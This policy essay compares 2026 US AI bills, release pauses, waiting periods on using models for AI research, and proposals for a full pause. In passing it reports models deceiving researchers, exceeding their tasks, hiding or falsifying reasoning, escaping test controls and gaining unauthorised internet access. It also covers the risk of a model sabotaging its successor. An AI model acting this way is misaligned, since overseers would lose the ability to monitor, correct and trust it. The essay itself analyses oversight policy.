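*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to writing a release pause into law. A developer could build an advanced model but would need approval before releasing it. Independent organisations would test the model. Hashim and his co-authors observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

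The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original version in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements, including audits and incident reports, varied with the size of the developer. That version was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

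The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating internal use. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used that liability rule to claim its clean-up costs. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which goes beyond any release pause.

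SAFE is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), her co-sponsor Sara Jacobs described the power to stop models as a targeted one for "serious and immediate danger." That emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until July 2028. A company that finished a new model every three months would have built about six by then.

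### Should a release need a licence?

The usual objection to licensing is delay. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that the administration's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A licence for release alone would mostly delay sales, because the company could keep developing during the review. A 30-day review would also be short compared with the three-to-seven-month lead that closed models have over the best open-weight ones. But an understaffed regulator could take much longer. Congress could allow a company to release its model if the regulator misses a deadline, although an overworked agency would then let models through unexamined.

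Critics also doubt that governments have the expertise. Regulators would need people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the developers, and those people can earn far more at the companies. Kwon and Casper regard the requirements as substantial but not unprecedented, since governments already supervise banks, nuclear plants and drug makers. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have already tested frontier models, so the government would not have to start from nothing. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent testers instead of government staff. That would make hiring easier, but developers who can choose their own testers may look for lenient ones.

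A licence may also favour companies that are already ahead. If an application cost $10 million, that would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Lighter rules for smaller developers, as in the original FRONTIER Act, would help, and the state laws reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company could also train a dangerous model. A threshold based on what the model can do would follow the risk more closely, though the company would have to pay for tests to find out whether the model exceeds it.

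Large companies do not necessarily want strict licensing, even if it would keep out competitors. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. One draft is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it suggests incumbents may use their influence to weaken rules at least as readily as to keep competitors out.

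Licensing also gives officials power over companies that need their approval to earn money. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration could use this power to extract concessions, perhaps for good purposes at first but later to restrict speech. This serious risk already exists under a framework that the public cannot read. A statute with published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would give companies some protection against political pressure, and would probably be better than informal approval by officials who can deny that they approved anything.

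A licence that covered only release would also give a company more reason to keep its best model to itself, where regulators see least, because selling the model would become harder while using it internally would not. Kwon and Casper suggest extending the safety requirements for released models to comparable internal ones. One possible penalty they list is a ban on releasing models until the company shows that its internal use complies. That would be a strong incentive for OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on sales, but a weak one for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which may not plan to sell anything for years.

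## Should development slow down as well as release?

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to help build the next one. Many people who fear losing control of AI consider this the most dangerous use of a model, and a release pause does not restrict it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes an early version of this objection. It argues that a frontier model can endanger outsiders as soon as the company starts using it, whereas testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

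By mid-2026, AI was already doing much of the development work. In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Anthropic also said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

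### How far ahead are internal models?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes scores for several unreleased models, so outsiders can compare these models with public ones.

The scores use a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to 100%, but the index can keep rising. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's version, AECI, also includes the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable to the public index. A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, so a gap is easiest to understand as the time models take to close it.

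Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compared Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. At that rate, the average gap is about two months of progress:

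5 / 29 × 12 ≈ 2.1 months

The gap between internal and public models varied a good deal. dprkay found two internal models that shared a date with a public one and were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of it, or about three weeks. The gap was much longer for Mythos Preview. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had the model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The public got a model of the same class nine weeks after the announcement.

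Brinton's figure covers one company over seven months, and it could be too low. METR's chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, but a small research team may have had it earlier. Staff also have other advantages over the public. *Model access for third parties* lists safeguards as one source of unequal access, because customers get a model that refuses some requests and employees may get one that doesn't. Employees can also run many more copies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suggested that companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as an outsider can. His estimate is rough, but even a much smaller multiple would make a two-month lead more valuable.

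### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A five-point gain that now takes two months would have taken about four months at the old pace.

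METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's extra help, Anthropic would have been progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Some of the acceleration would not have been visible in public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress.

The estimate is shaky. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR relied more on other evidence, but the public can't see most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that the information could speed up other developers. Even with full access, METR thought that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

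Benchmarks may also exaggerate how useful a model is in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. The extrapolated length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time was 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. This gap makes full automation of AI research look further away. But a model can speed up researchers without finishing a long project by itself, so the gap is weaker evidence against the acceleration METR measured.

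In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evidence so far supports preparing to slow down more clearly than it supports an emergency halt, though it comes from Anthropic, which controls what outsiders may read.

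### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents that behaved just as badly but was more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

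He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He wrote that with even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

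That argument also explains why Amodei does not want training to stop. Under his plan, outside evaluators would get employee-like access, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and whatever agreement was possible would be sought with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, he still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build it safely.

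The November essay proposes legislation that would restrict development as well as release. The government could block a company from training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. To limit recursive self-improvement, a company would also have to wait before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

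Amodei wants this limit because there is no obvious point at which using AI for AI research becomes dangerous. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and almost nobody worries about that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, and that successor could build the next, without any person taking part or understanding the result. A waiting period gives people time to examine each model before companies use it for AI research.

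*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two delays that Anthropic adopted without a law requiring them. The company will wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research on improving later models. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

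### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. A 90-day wait would then delay progress by 30 days, because researchers would spend 90 days on work they could have done in 60 with the new model. A 14-day wait would delay it by less than five days.

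Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, made a more generous calculation and was still appalled. He assumed that people would lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude and that research stopped completely during each wait. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then postpone the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. If each wait delayed research by only about five days, as in the example above, the total would be about four weeks.

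Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a much more detailed model to estimate the delay in reaching two milestones: the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
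| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The first row also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. If the rule covered only significant improvements, a company could avoid it by upgrading a model in steps too small to count.

Delaying one training run slows progress much less. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model somewhat underestimated the effect. Researchers can keep experimenting during the delay and then start the run with improved methods. The delay may still have been worthwhile, since Anthropic wanted the time for security work, not to slow the field.

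In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but the rule he proposed would provide two to five months by Lifland's estimate, unless the agency made the period much longer. Those months could still be useful if testers found a serious fault in that time, and 14 days gives Anthropic a chance to learn how to keep a new model out of its research. But a company can't study a new model's long-term behaviour in two weeks, and it may have trouble telling whether anything is wrong.

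### Patel's amendment

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the waiting period but would amend it so that companies could not use a model to help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler rule that companies should use only publicly released models for their own AI research, with no further wait. He did not think this would slow development enough by itself, but he considered the rule clear and little burden for companies that sell their models anyway.

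Patel expects companies to keep more models to themselves if nobody stops them. He points to the cost and trouble of a public launch, and thinks releases will also become unpopular once AI can do some office jobs from start to finish. Each launch would then threaten another group of workers, and a company could avoid angering them by using the model only for research. His rule would let the public and the government see what AI would soon be able to do.

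The rules differ a lot in practice, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's staff had the model by 24 February 2026 at the latest, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was a newer model, but Patel treats Fable as the public version of Mythos in his own example. If training had finished on 24 February, the rules would have allowed Anthropic to use Mythos Preview for research on better models from these dates:

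| Rule | Earliest date for AI research |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February |
| 14-day wait, as in Anthropic's experiment | 10 March |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes | 25 April to 25 May |
| Public release first, as Brinton proposes | 9 June |
| 90 days of public use first, as Patel proposes | 7 September |

The wait under Patel's rule would have been 195 days, more than twice the longest wait Amodei suggests as a starting point. If the 90-day count paused while Fable 5 was off the market in June, the wait would have been nearly three weeks longer.

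At present, a company that withholds its best model loses sales but can still use the model to help with research. Under either Brinton's rule or Patel's, it would lose that help too, so a release pause would also slow development. Supporters of a release pause who fear recursive self-improvement have a good reason to want such a rule.

The rule could also lead companies to cut safety testing short. Each extra week of testing before release would delay the model's use in research, so a company that feared losing its lead might launch too early. It could also offer a token release, at a very high price or with filters that block most requests, just to start the three-month wait. A law would have to specify how many people must be able to use the model and for what. Rivals could also train on the model's answers while its developer waited.

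### Is a model unsafe for the public also unsafe for research?

Patel says a company that withholds a model but uses it for research is like someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby. The comparison works if the danger comes from what the model does of its own accord. It works less well if the danger is misuse, because trusted staff can safely use a model that would be dangerous to release to the public.

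The two dangers call for different safeguards. A developer needs refusals that hold up against tricks, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and ways to vet and ban users to keep strangers from misusing a model. Guarding against a model that might sabotage its successor requires training it well, limiting what it can change, recording its actions, and having people check the code and data it produces. A classifier that recognises questions about nerve gas would not stop a model from hiding a flaw in the next model's training data.

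Patel's premise holds for one recent case, GPT-6.1 Astra, but not for another, Mythos Preview, on the evidence available when Anthropic restricted it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived researchers and went beyond its tasks. A model with those faults is even less suitable for a research system than for a customer's browser. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because almost anyone could have used it to write working attacks. That was a strong reason to keep it from the public, but it didn't suggest that the model would corrupt Anthropic's research.

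His argument is stronger for the models that frightened staff in November. A model that hides or falsifies its reasoning, as Mills's sources said some of these did, is hard to monitor even when only researchers use it.

Passing the public test would not show that a model is safe for research, even if Patel were right that every model unsafe for the public is also unsafe for research. Customers use a filtered version and can't give it access to the developer's training systems. Ninety days of public use might reveal that the model flatters people or invents facts, but not how it behaves when its output is unfiltered and it can alter its successor.

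A more direct rule would require safeguards for research itself. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not put internal safeguards in place. Patel's rule is cruder, but outsiders can at least see whether a model is on sale.

### Who wants a full pause?

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks a far longer slowdown is necessary. He thinks it will be many years before researchers know with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He concludes that the risk can't become very small without an international agreement.

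He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He would also prefer to cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Unlike a delay to one training run, a cap would limit experiments as well as large training runs.

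Häggström wants Anthropic to stop development regardless of what anyone else does. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's new offer amounts to slowing to 85. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent this, without waiting for competitors to promise the same.

People who agree with him call the policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". A writer named Alexander argued against it in *Against SURA*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in its defence. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, one company stopping gives the world a few extra months at most, and probably less if its researchers and computers go to a rival. The policy would achieve much more if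 the shock of seeing a leading company stop persuaded governments to restrain the others. Nobody knows how likely that is, because no leading company has tried the policy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also questions whether Anthropic's lead helps. Amodei says a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low and that the company could influence others from second place.

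In summer 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for a pause on development. He cited incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control during tests, and new viruses that Stanford researchers had made with AI. A pause on development would have addressed the danger of models escaping control during tests, which a pause on release alone would mostly have missed.

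In 2023, when the open letter was asking companies to stop training for six months, David Manheim accepted in *What's in a Pause?* that a voluntary pause could send a valuable signal, but only if it was not a "smokescreen" for companies to carry on as before and delay their releases slightly. A company could do this and still satisfy a release pause. That would be honest if the company said so, but the public might hear "pause" and assume that the risky work had stopped.

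Manheim did not support a unilateral halt either. He thought that without assurances, nobody would find a halt credible, and it would help the least responsible developers. He wanted every country to pass a law that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. No such body exists in 2026, so supporters of a full pause still have to solve the problem he described.

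### Who wants less?

*Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026) is a reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño blamed the Anthropic and Meta incidents on people who had set up the tests badly, and thought defenders had learned from the Hugging Face case about a kind of attack they had not foreseen. He argued for improving test sites instead of pausing, because a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders, who need the best models to stay ahead.

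His first point is weaker now than when he made it in August. It relied on Anthropic's account of its own mistakes, which the company later withdrew after finding that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly. The point about defenders is better. Open-weight models trail public ones by only a few months, so a pause limited to American companies would soon leave defenders with nothing stronger than attackers have. A pause that also bound Chinese developers would largely avoid this problem, and defenders would keep the models they already use.

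Londoño is also right that Sanders made the viruses sound worse than they were. They infect bacteria, and in the Stanford experiments they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of this type. Doctors might one day use them to treat infections that no longer respond to drugs. A method for designing working viruses could also have harmful uses, but Londoño's example shows that a full pause could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do far less harm, because scientists could still use each new model for medicine and only its use in building better AI would be restricted.

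Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. This is a reasonable complaint about a release pause, but it applies much less to Patel's rule, which he designed partly to make companies more open.

Some sceptics think any slowdown is impossible, or that the companies don't mean it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that there was "zero chance" of one. Even leaving China aside, he said, Elon Musk would never slow down. He also doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine. It came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and dramatic warnings can also advertise how powerful a product is. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by six weeks, which is some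 evidence of sincerity, but the company gave up little because the delay barely slows its progress.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI halted some of its own training twice within a few months. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

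Neither halt seems to have done the company lasting harm. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, shortly after the first pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the second. A leading developer can therefore stop its most important training for a couple of weeks, repair a fault and start again while competitors continue, which undermines the claim that competition makes every slowdown impossible.

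OpenAI's pauses don't show that a company could stop for a year. OpenAI chose when to start and finish them, had other models to sell, and in August continued training at a smaller scale. Investors may tolerate two weeks of repairs much more easily than a halt with no clear end. The pauses were also meant to fix particular safety problems, so they are weak evidence of how a company would behave if it had to slow down for the sake of everyone else. They are most useful as a precedent for an emergency rule under which a developer stops training when a model escapes its restrictions and resumes after fixing the cause.

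### What would inspectors have to check?

It is much harder for outsiders to find out whether a company has spent the past month using a model to improve its successor than to see whether the company is selling that model. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, but warns that talk of verifying such commitments is premature given the state of the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

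This is a bigger problem for rules that depend on showing that a model is safe than for rules based on time. An inspector can check whether 90 days have passed without judging a model's intentions. But somebody must decide when training ended, which can be unclear if a company keeps updating a model. The law must also define capabilities research. It could be unclear whether that includes using a model to fix a bug in the training software, or to do safety research that happens to make the next model better. And if a company is allowed to train a new model on the waiting model's answers, the wait would achieve much less.

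Some of what inspectors need is already measurable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure would help enforce a waiting period, and the last would help enforce Lifland's cap. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to these figures, which matters because a company could otherwise move work from one category to another. But METR's experience shows that evaluators may see the evidence and still have to withhold most of it from the public.

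The main options differ in which danger they address and in how much an outsider has to take on trust.

| Option | Risks it reduces | Main costs | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Misuse by the public, and faults that would reach many users at once | Lost sales, later benefits, and a wider gap between internal and public models | That the model is not on sale, which is easy, and that it has met the conditions for release, which is hard |
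| Waiting period before research use | Loss of control through rapid self-improvement, by giving people time to test each model | Slower research, and an advantage for developers outside the rule | When training ended, and which models worked on AI research |
| Public release before research use | The same, along with secrecy and the concentration of power | Pressure to release too early, more misuse, and a chance for rivals to copy the model | That the public has real access, and that the company's researchers did not start early |
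| Full pause on development | New dangers from more capable models, for as long as everyone complies; existing models stay risky | Delayed medical and other benefits, and a lost lead if others continue | That no company or country is secretly training a stronger model or doing the research for one |
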